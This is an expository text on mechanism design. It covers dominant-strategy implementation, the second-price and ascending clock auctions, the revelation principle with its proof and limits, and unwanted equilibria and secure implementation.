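# Dominant-strategy implementation, the revelation principle and sequential mechanisms

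## Social choice functions, mechanisms and dominant strategies

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory concerned with how to write rules for group decisions when the relevant facts are private. An auctioneer does not know what each bidder would be willing to pay, and a town council considering a new bridge does not know what it is worth to each resident. Both could ask, but people who understand how their answers will be used may have good reason to misreport. Dominant-strategy implementation is the strictest approach to this problem. The designer looks for rules that give every participant a strategy that is best for her whatever the others do, and that produce the intended decision when everyone follows such a strategy. Economists, social choice theorists and computer scientists have worked on the problem since the 1960s. Much of the recent work concerns rules that proceed in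 steps, such as an auction with a rising price, instead of collecting all the answers at once.

### The vocabulary

The agents are numbered 1 to n. Agent i's type tᵢ is her private information, which here means her preferences or valuations, and Tᵢ is the set of her possible types. A type profile t = (t₁, …, tₙ) lists one type for each agent, and t₋ᵢ is the same list without agent i's type. A is the set of possible outcomes, and uᵢ(a, tᵢ) is agent i's payoff from outcome a when her type is tᵢ. This payoff depends on her own type but not on the other agents' types, an assumption called private values.

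A social choice function assigns one outcome to every type profile:

f : T₁ × … × Tₙ → A

Take a seller with a single object and three possible buyers. The object is worth 10 to Ada, 7 to Ben and 4 to Clara. A buyer who gets it and pays p has a payoff of her value minus p, and a buyer who gets nothing and pays nothing has a payoff of zero. Let f be the function that gives the object to the person with the highest value and charges her the second-highest value, with ties going to the name that comes first in the alphabet. Then f(10, 7, 4) is "Ada gets the object and pays 7", which leaves her a payoff of 3. Had Ada's value been 6, f(6, 7, 4) would have been "Ben gets the object and pays 6". (The computer scientist Noam Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, keeps payments apart and reserves the term "social choice" for who wins. Here the outcome includes the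 payments, which shortens the formulas.)

The seller cannot apply f directly because she does not know the three numbers. She needs a mechanism, which consists of a set of actions Mᵢ for each agent i and a rule g that maps the agents' actions to an outcome.

g : M₁ × … × Mₙ → A

*Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li 2024) quotes a 1973 passage in which the economist Leonid Hurwicz pictured every agent at a console with dials, where the settings of all the dials together determine who gets what. A strategy sᵢ is a function from types to actions. For example, "bid 5" is an action, while "bid half of what the object is worth to me" is a strategy because it tells the agent what to do whatever her type is.

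A strategy is dominant if it is at least as good for the agent as any other, whatever the others do. In symbols, sᵢ is dominant if

uᵢ(g(sᵢ(tᵢ), m₋ᵢ), tᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(g(mᵢ′, m₋ᵢ), tᵢ)

for every type tᵢ, every alternative action mᵢ′ and every combination m₋ᵢ of actions by the others. This is weak dominance. The inequality allows ties, so an agent may have more than one dominant strategy.

A mechanism implements f in dominant strategies if the agents have dominant strategies s₁, …, sₙ such that g(s₁(t₁), …, sₙ(tₙ)) = f(t₁, …, tₙ) for every type profile. One such set of strategies is enough. Full implementation is stronger and requires all equilibria of the mechanism to lead to the outcome that f prescribes. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, calls the weaker version partial implementation.

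The simplest mechanism for any f is the direct mechanism, in which all agents simultaneously report a type and the designer applies f to the reports. In the notation above, Mᵢ = Tᵢ and g = f. Agents can lie. If truthful reporting is nevertheless a dominant strategy for every agent, f is strategy-proof:

uᵢ(f(tᵢ, t₋ᵢ), tᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(f(tᵢ′, t₋ᵢ), tᵢ)

for every agent i, every true type tᵢ, every false report tᵢ′ and every t₋ᵢ. Any mechanism that asks for something other than a complete report of one's type is indirect. A shop with a price tag is an indirect mechanism, because the customer only accepts or declines and never reveals how much more she would have paid.

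### The second-price auction

The direct mechanism for the seller's function is the sealed-bid second-price auction. Each buyer submits one bid, the highest bidder wins, and she pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid their values, Ada wins and pays 7.

Nisan motivates the payment rule by showing how the two more natural choices fail. If the winner pays nothing, everyone gains by exaggerating. If the winner pays her own bid, Ada gets a payoff of zero by bidding 10 and would do better with a bid just above 7, if she could guess that 7 was the bid to beat.

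Under the second-price rule, a bidder does not need to guess her rivals' bids. Let v be her value, and let r be the highest of those bids.

If r is below v, she wins the object at price r by bidding v and gains v − r. Any other bid above r gives the same result, because the price does not depend on her bid. A bid below r loses and gives her zero. So no deviation helps, and underbidding may forfeit a gain.

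If r is above v, bidding v loses and gives her a payoff of zero, as does any other bid below r. A bid above r wins, but she then pays more than the object is worth to her, so her payoff is negative. Again, no deviation from bidding v helps.

If r equals v, winning and losing are both worth zero, and her bid makes no difference to her.

These cases cover everything the rivals could do, so bidding one's value is dominant. Ben's payoffs, with his value of 7, show the pattern:

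| Highest rival bid | Ben bids 5 | Ben bids 7 | Ben bids 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No other column gives a higher payoff than the middle one in any row. But all three bids give the same payoff in two of the four rows, so a bidder who did not bid her value could go through many auctions without lowering her payoff.

Menus give a shorter version of the same argument. An agent's menu is the set of outcomes she can obtain by varying her own report while the others' reports stay fixed. If Ben bids 7 and Clara bids 4, Ada's menu is to get the object for 7 or to get nothing and pay nothing. Her bid determines which option she gets but doesn't change the options, and a truthful bid always gets her the one she prefers.

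It matters that the winner pays the highest rival bid rather than some other rival's bid. Suppose the winner paid the third-highest bid. If everyone bid truthfully, Ada would win and pay 4. Ben could then gain 3 by bidding 11, since he would win and pay 4. Vickrey considered this variant in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, the 1961 article that introduced economists to the second-price rule, and rejected it because bidders would again have to think about one another.

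### The same function, played in steps

Now let the seller use an ascending clock auction. A price starts at zero and rises. At each moment every bidder either stays in or quits, and quitting is final. When only one bidder remains, the clock stops and she buys the object at the price showing. If each bidder stays in until the price reaches her value, Clara leaves at 4 and Ben at 7, and Ada wins at 7. The winner and the price are the same as in the sealed-bid auction. This holds for any values, because the bidder with the highest value is the last one left and the clock stops when the runner-up leaves. (The match is exact when the price rises continuously, as Vickrey assumed for simplicity. With a price that jumps a dollar at a time, it can be off by about a dollar.)

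The clock auction is a sequential mechanism, in which agents play in steps and may learn something about earlier moves before they act. A game tree represents such a mechanism. At each node one agent chooses an action, each branch leaving the node is an action available to her, and each path through the tree ends in an outcome. An information set is a group of nodes that the agent choosing cannot tell apart, so she must choose the same action at all of them. The sealed-bid auction can also be drawn as a tree, with Ada bidding first, then Ben, then Clara. But Ben does not see Ada's bid, so all of his nodes lie in a single information set, and the order of moves does not matter. In the clock auction, a bidder who has seen Clara leave at 4 is at a different information set from one who sees Clara still in.

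A strategy in a sequential mechanism is a complete contingent plan that specifies an action at each of the agent's information sets, including those that her own earlier choices rule out. If Mᵢ is the set of such plans, the definitions of dominance and implementation apply unchanged.

A plan in the clock auction can be more elaborate than a single number. Ada might decide to leave at 6 if Clara is still in at 3, and otherwise to stay until 12. Such plans do not help her. While she stays in, the others see only that she has not left, so the price r at which the last of them quits does not depend on her later plans. If she is still in at r, she gets the object for r; if she has already left, she gets nothing. Her menu has the same two items as in the sealed-bid auction, and staying until the price reaches her value of 10 secures the better one whatever r is. Staying in until the price reaches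 one's value is therefore a dominant strategy.

Vickrey began with the ordinary open auction, where people call out bids until nobody will go higher. He saw that it ends at about the second-highest value, and looked for a sealed-bid procedure that would be what he called "logically isomorphic" to it. A bid in the sealed auction corresponds to a quitting price in the open one. The correspondence is logically sound, but bidders can see their best strategy more easily when the price rises on a clock. The theory of obviously strategy-proof mechanisms aims to define this difference.

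### Why dominance is the most demanding standard

The inequality that defines a dominant strategy has to hold against every combination of actions by the others, sensible or not. If Ben misreads the form and bids 50, Ada still cannot improve on her bid of 10. To predict that she will bid 10, an observer has to assume that she knows her own value, understands the rules and prefers more to less, but does not have to assume anything about her beliefs about Ben and Clara. Maskin and Sjostrom (2002), in *Implementation Theory*, describe dominance as the most demanding of the usual requirements because agents need not form any conjecture about one another. Vickrey also saw a practical advantage, since a bidder in a second-price auction only has to work out what the article is worth to her and does not have to study the whole market to outguess her rivals.

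Bidders in a pay-your-bid auction have no dominant strategy. Vickrey studied the case in which every bidder's value is drawn from the same uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and everyone knows this. In equilibrium, each of N bidders bids (N − 1)/N of her value, so with three bidders each bids two-thirds of it. The equilibrium bid depends on the distribution, the number of bidders and each bidder's confidence that the others have done the same calculation. If a bidder is wrong about any of these, two-thirds may be a poor bid.

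Nash equilibrium requires only that each agent's action be a best reply to the actions the others take. Applying it usually assumes that everyone knows everyone's type. Bayesian Nash equilibrium allows types to stay private, but each agent's strategy need only be best on average, given the probabilities she assigns to the others' types and assuming they play their equilibrium strategies.

Ex post equilibrium lies between these and dominance. Strategies form an ex post equilibrium if each agent's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies for every realisation of the types. An agent needs no probabilities over the others' types, but she relies on the others to follow their equilibrium strategies. This reliance will matter for sequential mechanisms, in which an agent can react to what she has seen.

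Dominant-strategy implementation is a demanding standard, so fewer social choice functions meet it. Maskin and Sjostrom report mainly negative results for dominant strategies and far more positive ones for Nash equilibrium and its refinements. However, Sen (2021), in *Implementation in Undominated Strategies via Bounded Mechanisms*, points out that whether a mechanism works in dominant strategies does not depend on the agents' beliefs, so a designer who knows nothing about those beliefs can still use it.

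### Hurwicz and Vickrey

The general theory goes back to Hurwicz, who took up a problem Friedrich Hayek posed in 1945, that no one person has all the information needed to use resources well. According to the Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007), Hurwicz in 1960 defined a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages and a fixed rule assigns an outcome to every collection of messages. This definition made it possible to compare markets, planning boards and votes on the same footing. In 1972 he added incentive compatibility, the requirement that truthful reporting be in each participant's interest. His formal condition was that truth be a Nash equilibrium when each agent reports her own characteristics. Maskin and Sjostrom observe that this already makes truth-telling a dominant strategy. This follows because the condition must hold whatever the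 others' true characteristics are, and any report the others might make is the truth for some characteristics they might have.

In his 1961 article, Vickrey considered whether a state marketing agency could correct a market with too few buyers and sellers. The agency would need honest reports of supply and demand from firms that stood to gain by misreporting. He found a payment scheme that removed this gain, but the agency paid out more than it took in, and he doubted that anyone could justify the expense. This problem does not arise in the sale of a single object, because the payment that makes honesty safe goes to the seller. Lucking Reiley notes that economists generally credited Vickrey with inventing the second-price auction, but Li points out that sellers of postage stamps were already using it by 1893.

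The stamp dealers had a rule that worked for one function in one setting. For a general theory, we need to find which social choice functions some mechanism can implement in dominant strategies, and the revelation principle narrows this search to direct mechanisms. We also need to know what a designer gains or loses by implementing the same function with a mechanism in which people act in steps instead of all at once, as with the clock and the sealed bids.

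## The revelation principle and its proof

By the revelation principle for dominant strategies, if some mechanism implements a social choice function f in dominant strategies, then f is strategy-proof. The converse also holds, because the direct mechanism, which asks people for their types and applies f, implements f whenever f is strategy-proof. A designer who wants to know whether f can be implemented in dominant strategies therefore only needs to check the direct mechanism, not every possible auction, ballot or bargaining procedure.

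### The proof

Suppose a mechanism with outcome rule g implements f, and let s₁, …, sₙ be the dominant strategies, so that g(s₁(t₁), …, sₙ(tₙ)) = f(t₁, …, tₙ) for every type profile. Take any agent i, any true type tᵢ, any false report tᵢ′ and any reports t₋ᵢ by the others. Let s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ) be the actions the others' strategies prescribe for the types t₋ᵢ.

Because sᵢ is dominant, for every action mᵢ′ and every combination m₋ᵢ,

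uᵢ(g(sᵢ(tᵢ), m₋ᵢ), tᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(g(mᵢ′, m₋ᵢ), tᵢ).

Since this holds for all actions, it holds for the action agent i would have taken if her type had been tᵢ′, and for the actions that the others' strategies prescribe. Put sᵢ(tᵢ′) for mᵢ′ and s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ) for m₋ᵢ:

uᵢ(g(sᵢ(tᵢ), s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ)), tᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(g(sᵢ(tᵢ′), s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ)), tᵢ).

On both sides g now acts on the agents' strategies, and that composition is f:

uᵢ(f(tᵢ, t₋ᵢ), tᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(f(tᵢ′, t₋ᵢ), tᵢ).

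This is the definition of a strategy-proof function, so the proof is complete.

Suppose every agent has a proxy that asks for her type and then plays the original game for her, using her dominant strategy for the type she reports. She cannot gain by lying, because the proxy would then take an action she could have taken herself in the original game, and no such action does better than the one her strategy prescribes for her true type. This holds whether or not the others are honest with their proxies, because her strategy is best against whatever they do.

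Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979), in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, gave the proof in this form and called the composed mechanism the "equivalent direct mechanism". They also pointed out that the direct mechanism may have untruthful equilibria that the original mechanism lacked.

The same composition fails for Nash equilibrium when the agents know one another's types. Novikov explains that each agent's equilibrium action then depends on everyone's type. Ada's report would go to Ben's proxy as well as her own, so a lie would change both their actions. The original equilibrium guarantees only that she cannot gain by changing her own action while Ben's stays the same.

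### An auction that charges double

Suppose the seller from the previous section announces that the highest bidder wins and pays twice the second-highest bid. Bidding one's value can now lead to a loss. If Ada, Ben and Clara bid 10, 7 and 4, Ada pays 14 for an object worth 10 to her.

Let v be a bidder's value and r the highest rival bid. If she wins, she pays 2r whatever she bid, so she wants to win when r is below v/2 and lose when r is above it. A bid of v/2 achieves this for every r. If r equals v/2, winning and losing are both worth zero to her. Bidding half her value is therefore a dominant strategy. The bids are 5, 3.5 and 2, so Ada wins and pays 7.

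To build the direct mechanism, the seller asks for values, halves each report and applies her original rule to the halves. The highest report wins, and the winner pays twice half of the second-highest report, which is the second-highest report itself, so this is a second-price auction. Each false report has the same effect as some bid in the original mechanism. If Ben, whose value is 7, reports 12, the mechanism bids 6 for him, which beats Ada's 5, and he pays 10 and loses 3. He would also have lost 3 by bidding 6 in the original mechanism.

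The principle is most useful for proving impossibility results. For example, Ben gains from overbidding when the winner pays the third-highest bid, so the function "the highest value wins and pays the third-highest value" is not strategy-proof. By the revelation principle, no mechanism can implement this function in dominant strategies, however many rounds the mechanism has and whatever it asks the bidders.

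The principle also makes the search finite when there are finitely many types. If three bidders have values that are whole numbers from 1 to 10, each bidder has 10 possible true values, 9 possible lies for each, and 100 combinations of rival reports. A computer therefore has to check 9,000 inequalities per bidder, or 27,000 in total, instead of searching an unlimited number of games.

### Games played in steps

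The proof does not require the agents to move at the same time. In a sequential mechanism, sᵢ(tᵢ) is agent i's complete plan for the game tree, and g maps each combination of plans to the outcome at the end of the path they produce. The proof then applies unchanged. In the clock auction, Ben reports his value of 7 to his proxy, which stays in until the price reaches 7. If all three bidders have such proxies, the result is again the second-price auction.

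*Optimal Mechanisms for Selling Information* (2012) accordingly states the principle for equilibria of a "possibly complicated and interactive mechanism". Under weak dominance, then, a designer who collects reports once can implement any function that she could implement by letting people act in turn.

The argument in fact gives a little more than this. The second step of the proof compares agent i's actions only against actions that the others' strategies prescribe for some types they might have. An ex post equilibrium already guarantees that inequality. So if a sequential mechanism implements f in ex post equilibrium, f is strategy-proof, even if some agent's plan stops being best when another agent departs from hers. (This relies on private values.)

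The reduction turns a sequential mechanism with dominant strategies into a direct one, but splitting a direct mechanism into steps can destroy the dominant strategies, because agents may then react to what they see. The reduction also does not preserve how easy it is to recognise a strategy as dominant. Obviously strategy-proof mechanisms have their own revelation principle.

### Menus

The revelation principle lets the designer consider only direct mechanisms, but she still has to determine which of them are truthful. A function f is strategy-proof exactly when, for every agent i and all reports t₋ᵢ by the others, there is a set of outcomes Bᵢ(t₋ᵢ), called a menu, such that for every type tᵢ, f(tᵢ, t₋ᵢ) is one of the outcomes in the menu that type tᵢ likes best. The menu may depend on the others' reports but not on agent i's.

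Suppose first that such sets exist. Agent i gets an element of Bᵢ(t₋ᵢ) whatever she reports. A truthful report gets her a best element of that set, so she can't gain by lying, and f is strategy-proof.

Now suppose that f is strategy-proof, and let agent i's menu Bᵢ(t₋ᵢ) be the set of all outcomes f(tᵢ′, t₋ᵢ) over her possible reports tᵢ′. Her own report cannot change this menu, because the menu already includes the outcome of every report she could make. It contains f(tᵢ, t₋ᵢ), and because f is strategy-proof, type tᵢ likes this outcome at least as much as any other in the menu.

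The third-price rule fails this test. When Ada reports 10 and Clara 4, Ben's menu is to get the object for 4 or get nothing. He would rather have the object for 4, but the rule gives him nothing if he reports truthfully.

Economists call this result the taxation principle. A government that cannot observe people's abilities can publish a tax schedule and let everyone choose how much to earn. This has the same effect as asking each person for her ability and assigning her the income and tax she would have chosen from the schedule.

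When agents can make payments, the menu becomes a list of prices. Schwartz and Wen (2008), in *A Revelation Principle for Dominant Strategy Implementation*, studied settings in which each agent buys or sells some quantity and her payoff is her value for it minus what she pays. Suppose Ada faces prices of 10 for a first unit and 15 for a second, and values them at 18 and 12. She gains 8 from buying one unit and 5 from buying two, so the mechanism gives her one. Her report can affect how many units she gets but not the prices, so lying could only get her the wrong quantity.

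Schwartz and Wen proved that every dominant-strategy direct mechanism in their setting has this form, apart from a lump sum that the agent's own report cannot affect. They recovered the schedule from the mechanism by setting the price of each unit at the marginal value of the lowest type who receives it. Their proof assumes that higher types value every additional unit at least as much as lower types do.

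They used the result to find how much requiring dominant strategies reduces the gains from bilateral trade, where one seller and one buyer each know only their own value. The best dominant-strategy mechanism that neither needs a subsidy nor leaves a surplus is a fixed price that each side can accept or refuse. When the two values are uniformly distributed, it loses 11% of the gains available under Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

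### Burkov and the later discoverers

Vladimir Burkov, a control theorist at the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow, had the idea behind the menu result several years before economists formulated the revelation principle. He introduced what he called the fair play principle in 1969 and published it in a journal in 1970 and in English in 1971. He considered a planned organisation in which a central body assigns production plans to its units without knowing their costs, and the units report estimates of those costs. Burkov proposed that the centre assign each unit the plan that would be best for the unit if its estimate were true.

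Suppose the centre pays 10 per unit of output, and a factory with productivity r spends q²/(2r) to make q units. The factory's profit is highest at q = 10r, so the centre assigns it an output of ten times its reported productivity. A factory with r = 2 that reports honestly has to make 20 units and earns 100. If it reports 1 or 3, it has to make 10 or 30 units and earns 75 either way. Honest reporting is best for the factory because its report cannot change the price of 10.

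Novikov explains how this relates to the Western results. Burkov and Enaleev proved the exact two-part theorem in 1985. One part, the menu characterisation, is that truthful reporting is dominant if and only if every agent receives the best element of a set that her own message cannot change. This part identifies which direct mechanisms are truthful but does not establish that direct mechanisms can replace all others.

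The other part comes closer to the revelation principle. According to it, some fair play mechanism is optimal for a planner who has a fixed incentive scheme and judges a mechanism by its worst result over the unknown parameters. Later books from Burkov's school prove only that fair play mechanisms are as good as any other when there is a single agent, and for several agents only in particular classes such as resource allocation. For several agents in Nash equilibrium, fair play mechanisms may be worse than the best mechanism, and the school treats the general question as open. Burkov had the menu idea first, but the revelation principle as proved above, for any number of agents and any mechanism with dominant strategies, comes from the Western literature. Neither side cited the other at the early stage.

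The philosopher Allan Gibbard composed the outcome rule with dominant strategies in 1973 while proving an impossibility theorem about voting. Dasgupta and colleagues published the general statement of the principle for dominant strategies in April 1979, and Roger Myerson established it for Bayesian Nash equilibrium in a paper the same year. Attributions vary. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, for example, credit Green and Laffont (1977) and Harris and Townsend along with Myerson.

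### Where the principle fails

The proof assumes that an agent of any type can report any other type, and that doing so costs her nothing. Kephart (2017), in *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, gives a counterexample with one seller, Pam, and one buyer, Beth. Pam's crate of produce is fresh, decent or rotten, and she gets 20 if Beth accepts it. Beth wants to accept fresh and decent crates and reject rotten ones. She can only judge a crate by its looks, which Pam can alter with dyes and scents at these costs:

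| True grade | To look fresh | To look decent | To look rotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decent | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Rotten | 30 | 10 | 0 |

Under a truthful mechanism Pam leaves the produce alone, so Beth has to accept crates that look decent. Pam would then spend 10 to make a rotten crate look decent and get 20 for it. But Beth can achieve her aim by accepting only crates that look fresh. Pam then gains 10 by dyeing a decent crate, which costs 10, but would lose 10 by dyeing a rotten one, which costs 30. The composition in the proof fails because the owner of a rotten crate must spend 30 to imitate the owner of a decent one in Beth's mechanism, but only 10 in the direct mechanism.

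Limited lies are the special case in which each misreport either costs nothing or is impossible. Kephart gives the example of an online marketplace where a trader can pretend to have arrived later than she did but not earlier. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, identified exactly when the revelation principle still holds in this special case. Whenever one type can pass for a second, and the second for a third, the first must also be able to pass for the third. The crate example violates this condition if rotten produce can pass for decent and decent for fresh, but rotten cannot pass for fresh. Kephart and Conitzer (2021), in the journal version of the thesis, found the corresponding conditions for costly lies.

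Roland Strausz argued in 2016 that the principle survives if one counts the evidence an agent produces as part of the outcome. Beth would ask Pam to name the grade, and Pam would answer honestly. If the crate was decent, Beth would tell her to make it look fresh and then accept it. Kephart grants this but finds it of little use to Beth, who would already have to know which appearance to demand from each grade, and that is the hard part to find out. According to *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021), when lies are limited and the principle fails, finding an optimal mechanism is NP-hard even with only two outcomes and agents who all have the same payoffs, so no efficient general method is known.

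The designer must also be committed to applying f to the reports, whatever she learns from them. Suppose a factory can make either 80 or 100 units, with equal probability, and prefers a lower quota. If the quota exceeds its capacity, it produces nothing. A planner who asks no questions sets a quota of 80, since that yields 80 for certain and a quota of 100 yields 50 on average. A mechanism without reports thus gives a quota of 80 in either case. But if the planner asks for the capacity and is free to act on the answer, she sets a quota of 100 when the factory reports 100. The factory foresees this and reports 80, so truthful reporting is not an equilibrium. Novikov mentions work by Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole on planners of this kind, whose demands rise with what they learn. *The revelation principle fails when the format of each agent's strategy is an action* (2020) credits Bester and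 Strausz with showing that the principle may fail under imperfect commitment.

Agents' commitment can matter as well. *Optimal Mechanisms for Selling Information* reports that a single round of truthful reporting is not enough when buyers can walk away partway through and their own information is correlated with the seller's.

The last assumption concerns how agents value lotteries. The proof above needed no probabilities because each strategy picked a single action. If agents may randomise between actions they like equally, the proof also requires them to maximise expected utility. Phade and Anantharam (2021), in *Mechanism Design for Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Agents*, examined agents who follow prospect theory, a model in which people distort probabilities when they weigh risks. In their example, an agent may choose among three options:

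- Option a pays 4.60 or nothing, with equal chances.
- Option b pays 3.30 or 1, with equal chances.
- Option c pays 1.99 for certain.

She gives an even chance of the better prize a weight of only 0.43, so a and b are each worth 2 to her. Tossing a coin between them is a dominant strategy, because both are worth more than c, which she values at 1.99. In the direct mechanism she reports her type and the designer tosses the coin, so she faces a single lottery over four equally likely prizes. She values this lottery at 1.9851, whereas an expected-utility maximiser who valued a and b at 2 would value it at 2. She therefore lies to get c.

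Phade and Anantharam restore the principle by having the designer toss the coin and announce the result before anyone reports. The agent then compares c with a alone or with b alone, and truthful reporting is again a dominant strategy.

Even when all these assumptions hold, the principle guarantees that a truthful equilibrium exists but does not rule out others. *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (Whitmeyer, 2026) proves a converse for Bayesian Nash equilibrium. If replacing a mechanism with a truthful direct one is never to leave the designer worse off, in any environment, she must judge every mechanism by the equilibrium she likes best. An indirect mechanism can include an extra message solely to eliminate bad equilibria. A direct mechanism has exactly as many reports as types, so it may be unable to include that message.

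## Dominant-strategy mechanisms with unwanted equilibria

Suppose Ada, Ben and Clara value an object at 10, 7 and 4 and bid for it in a sealed-bid second-price auction. If Clara bids 20 and the other two bid 0, she wins, pays nothing and gains 4, and no other bid would gain her more. To win, Ada or Ben would have to bid at least 20 and pay 20, which is more than the object is worth to either of them. Nobody can gain by changing only their own bid, so these bids form a Nash equilibrium. The object goes to the person who values it least, and the seller gets nothing.

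Ada and Ben are bidding badly. While Clara bids 20, a bid of 10 would do just as well for Ada as her bid of 0, and it would do better if Clara bid 5. The equilibrium doesn't depend on the bidders knowing one another's values. If no value can exceed 20, the same bids are best replies to one another whatever the values are, so they form an ex post equilibrium.

Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007), in *Secure implementation*, mapped the equilibria for two bidders and found a large region of bad ones. If only Ada and Ben take part, every pair of bids with Ben at 10 or more and Ada at 7 or less is an equilibrium in which Ben wins.

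The revelation principle thus establishes only partial implementation. How demanding full implementation is depends on which equilibria count. When bids can be any amount, a bidder's only dominant bid is her value, so the second-price auction achieves full implementation if only combinations of dominant strategies count, but not if all Nash equilibria do.

### Several dominant strategies

A strategy-proof direct mechanism can have unwanted equilibria in dominant strategies only if some agent is indifferent between different outcomes. If two strategies are both dominant for the same type, each is at least as good as the other whatever the other agents do, so the agent is indifferent between the two resulting outcomes. If her preferences are strict, those outcomes must be the same. Replacing agents' truthful reports one at a time with other dominant strategies therefore never changes the result.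 Mizukami and Wakayama (2006) point out in *Dominant Strategy Implementation in Economic Environments* that truthful, direct and indirect implementation coincide when preferences are strict. Every strategy-proof function is then fully implemented in dominant strategies by its direct mechanism.

Indifference is common in economic settings, because a person who cares only about her own share is indifferent about who gets the rest. Repullo (1985), in *Implementation in Dominant Strategies under Complete and Incomplete Information*, gave an example with two agents, two types each and four outcomes. The payoffs are:

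| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, type 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Ada, type 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Ben, type 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Ben, type 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The social choice function selects a if Ada and Ben are both type 1, b if only Ben is type 2, c if only Ada is type 2, and d if both are type 2.

In the direct mechanism, Ada's report decides between a and c if Ben reports type 1, and between b and d if he reports type 2. When she is of type 1, she is indifferent in both cases, so both reports are dominant for her. The same holds for Ben. If both are of type 1 but report type 2, the outcome is d instead of a.

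Economists disagree about how much this matters. Maskin and Sjostrom call multiple dominant strategies "typically much less worrisome" than multiple Nash equilibria, and Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin thought it reasonable to expect people to tell the truth when they gain nothing by lying. Mizukami and Wakayama reply that an indifferent agent has no reason to prefer the truth either, and that participants in experiments sometimes choose spiteful strategies. In Repullo's example, the agents may be tempted to lie for mutual benefit rather than out of spite, since both get 4 from d and only 2 from a.

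### Adding actions

Repullo's indirect mechanism gives each agent a third action:

| | Ben: 1 | Ben: 2 | Ben: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ada: 1** | a | b | b |
| **Ada: 2** | c | d | c |
| **Ada: 3** | c | b | a |

If Ben takes action 3, Ada of type 1 gets 4 from action 1 and only 2 from either of the others, so action 1 is now her only dominant strategy. Action 2 is the only dominant strategy for type 2, and the same holds for Ben. The mechanism therefore fully implements the function in dominant strategies, which the direct mechanism could not do. Nobody takes action 3 in equilibrium, but its availability matters because a dominant strategy has to be best against everything the other agent could do.

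Mizukami and Wakayama showed that the direct mechanism implements a function in dominant strategies if and only if the function meets two conditions. It must be strategy-proof, and if a change in an agent's report never affects her own payoff, whatever the others report, that change must never affect the outcome. Repullo's function violates the second condition because Ada, when she is type 1, can change the outcome from a to c without affecting her own payoff.

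They also gave conditions under which some mechanism, possibly an indirect one, fully implements every strategy-proof function:

- Some outcome w is at least as bad for everyone as anything the function selects.
- The designer can give one agent an outcome as good for her as any she might name, while leaving everyone else no better off than under w.
- Any two types of the same agent rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, and each type strictly prefers her favourite of the pair to w.

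In their mechanism, each agent either reports her type or names two outcomes. If everyone reports a type, the designer applies f. If exactly one agent reports a type, she gets the outcome her reported type likes best among w and the named outcomes, and the others get nothing better than w. Otherwise, the outcome is w.

Suppose Ada prefers apples to pears but reports the opposite. If Ben and Clara both name "Ada gets the apples" and "Ada gets the pears", she ends up with the pears. Because they might do this, telling the truth is her only dominant strategy. If different types disagree about some pair of bundles, the conditions hold in exchange economies where people can throw goods away, since w can be the outcome in which everyone has nothing. If people cannot throw goods away, a different mechanism works for three or more agents.

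However, this remedy creates unwanted Nash equilibria of its own. If Ben and Clara both name only w and Ada reports her type, all three get nothing, and none of them can do better by deviating alone.

In *Strong Implementation of Social Choice Functions in Dominant Strategies*, Krumke and Thielen studied settings with payments and finitely many types. They proved an augmented revelation principle. If some mechanism fully implements f in dominant strategies, then so does a mechanism in which each agent can report any of her types or take an additional action, and truthful reporting is an equilibrium. The proof takes one equilibrium of the original mechanism, relabels the action each type uses with the name of that type, and keeps the unused actions. Repullo's mechanism already has this form.

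They also showed how to build such a mechanism. The procedure starts with a truthful direct mechanism and searches for a bad dominant pair, which is a true type profile and a false one such that every false report is dominant but the outcome is wrong. Some of the other agents then get a new action, a "flag", that makes one of the lies unprofitable when they use it. The agent whose lie is targeted gets a "counter-flag", and small fines ensure that neither flags nor counter-flags are dominant. The number of bad pairs is at most the square of the number of type profiles, so the procedure ends after polynomially many steps. Checking a proposed solution is therefore fast, which places the problem in NP. Krumke and Thielen suspect that it is among the hardest problems in NP.

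Repullo proved that every Nash outcome of the direct mechanism is also a Nash outcome of the indirect mechanism it came from, so the indirect mechanism's extra actions cannot remove any of these outcomes. In the direct mechanism, a lie that is a best reply does at least as well as the truth. The truth has the same effect as a dominant action in the indirect mechanism, and no action there does better than a dominant one. The action with the same effect as the lie is therefore a best reply there too. In his example, if both agents are of type 1 and both take action 2, the outcome is d and each gets 4, the highest payoff in the table.

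### Secure implementation

Repullo concluded that designers should aim for Nash or Bayesian implementation instead. Saijo and colleagues were also concerned about unwanted equilibria, but objected that these alternatives lose the independence from beliefs that dominant strategies provide. They proposed secure implementation, under which a mechanism implements f if the agents have dominant strategies that lead to f's outcome and every Nash equilibrium leads to it too.

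A function can be securely implemented exactly when it is strategy-proof and has what they call the rectangular property. Let t be the true type profile and t′ the reported one. The property states that if

uᵢ(f(tᵢ′, t₋ᵢ′), tᵢ) = uᵢ(f(tᵢ, t₋ᵢ′), tᵢ) for every agent i,

then f(t′) = f(t). Under a strategy-proof function the truth is always a best reply, so a lie is a best reply only if it does equally well. The equations therefore describe the Nash equilibria of the direct mechanism, and the property requires all of them to have the right outcome. The second-price auction fails this test. Against the other bids of 0, 0 and 20, each bidder does equally well with her own bid and with her true value, yet the winner is Clara instead of Ada.

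Secure implementation has its own revelation principle. If any mechanism securely implements f, the direct mechanism does too, so adding actions to it does not help. When both conditions hold, the direct mechanism also gives the outcome f prescribes with probability one in every Bayesian Nash equilibrium, whatever common beliefs the agents hold about the types.

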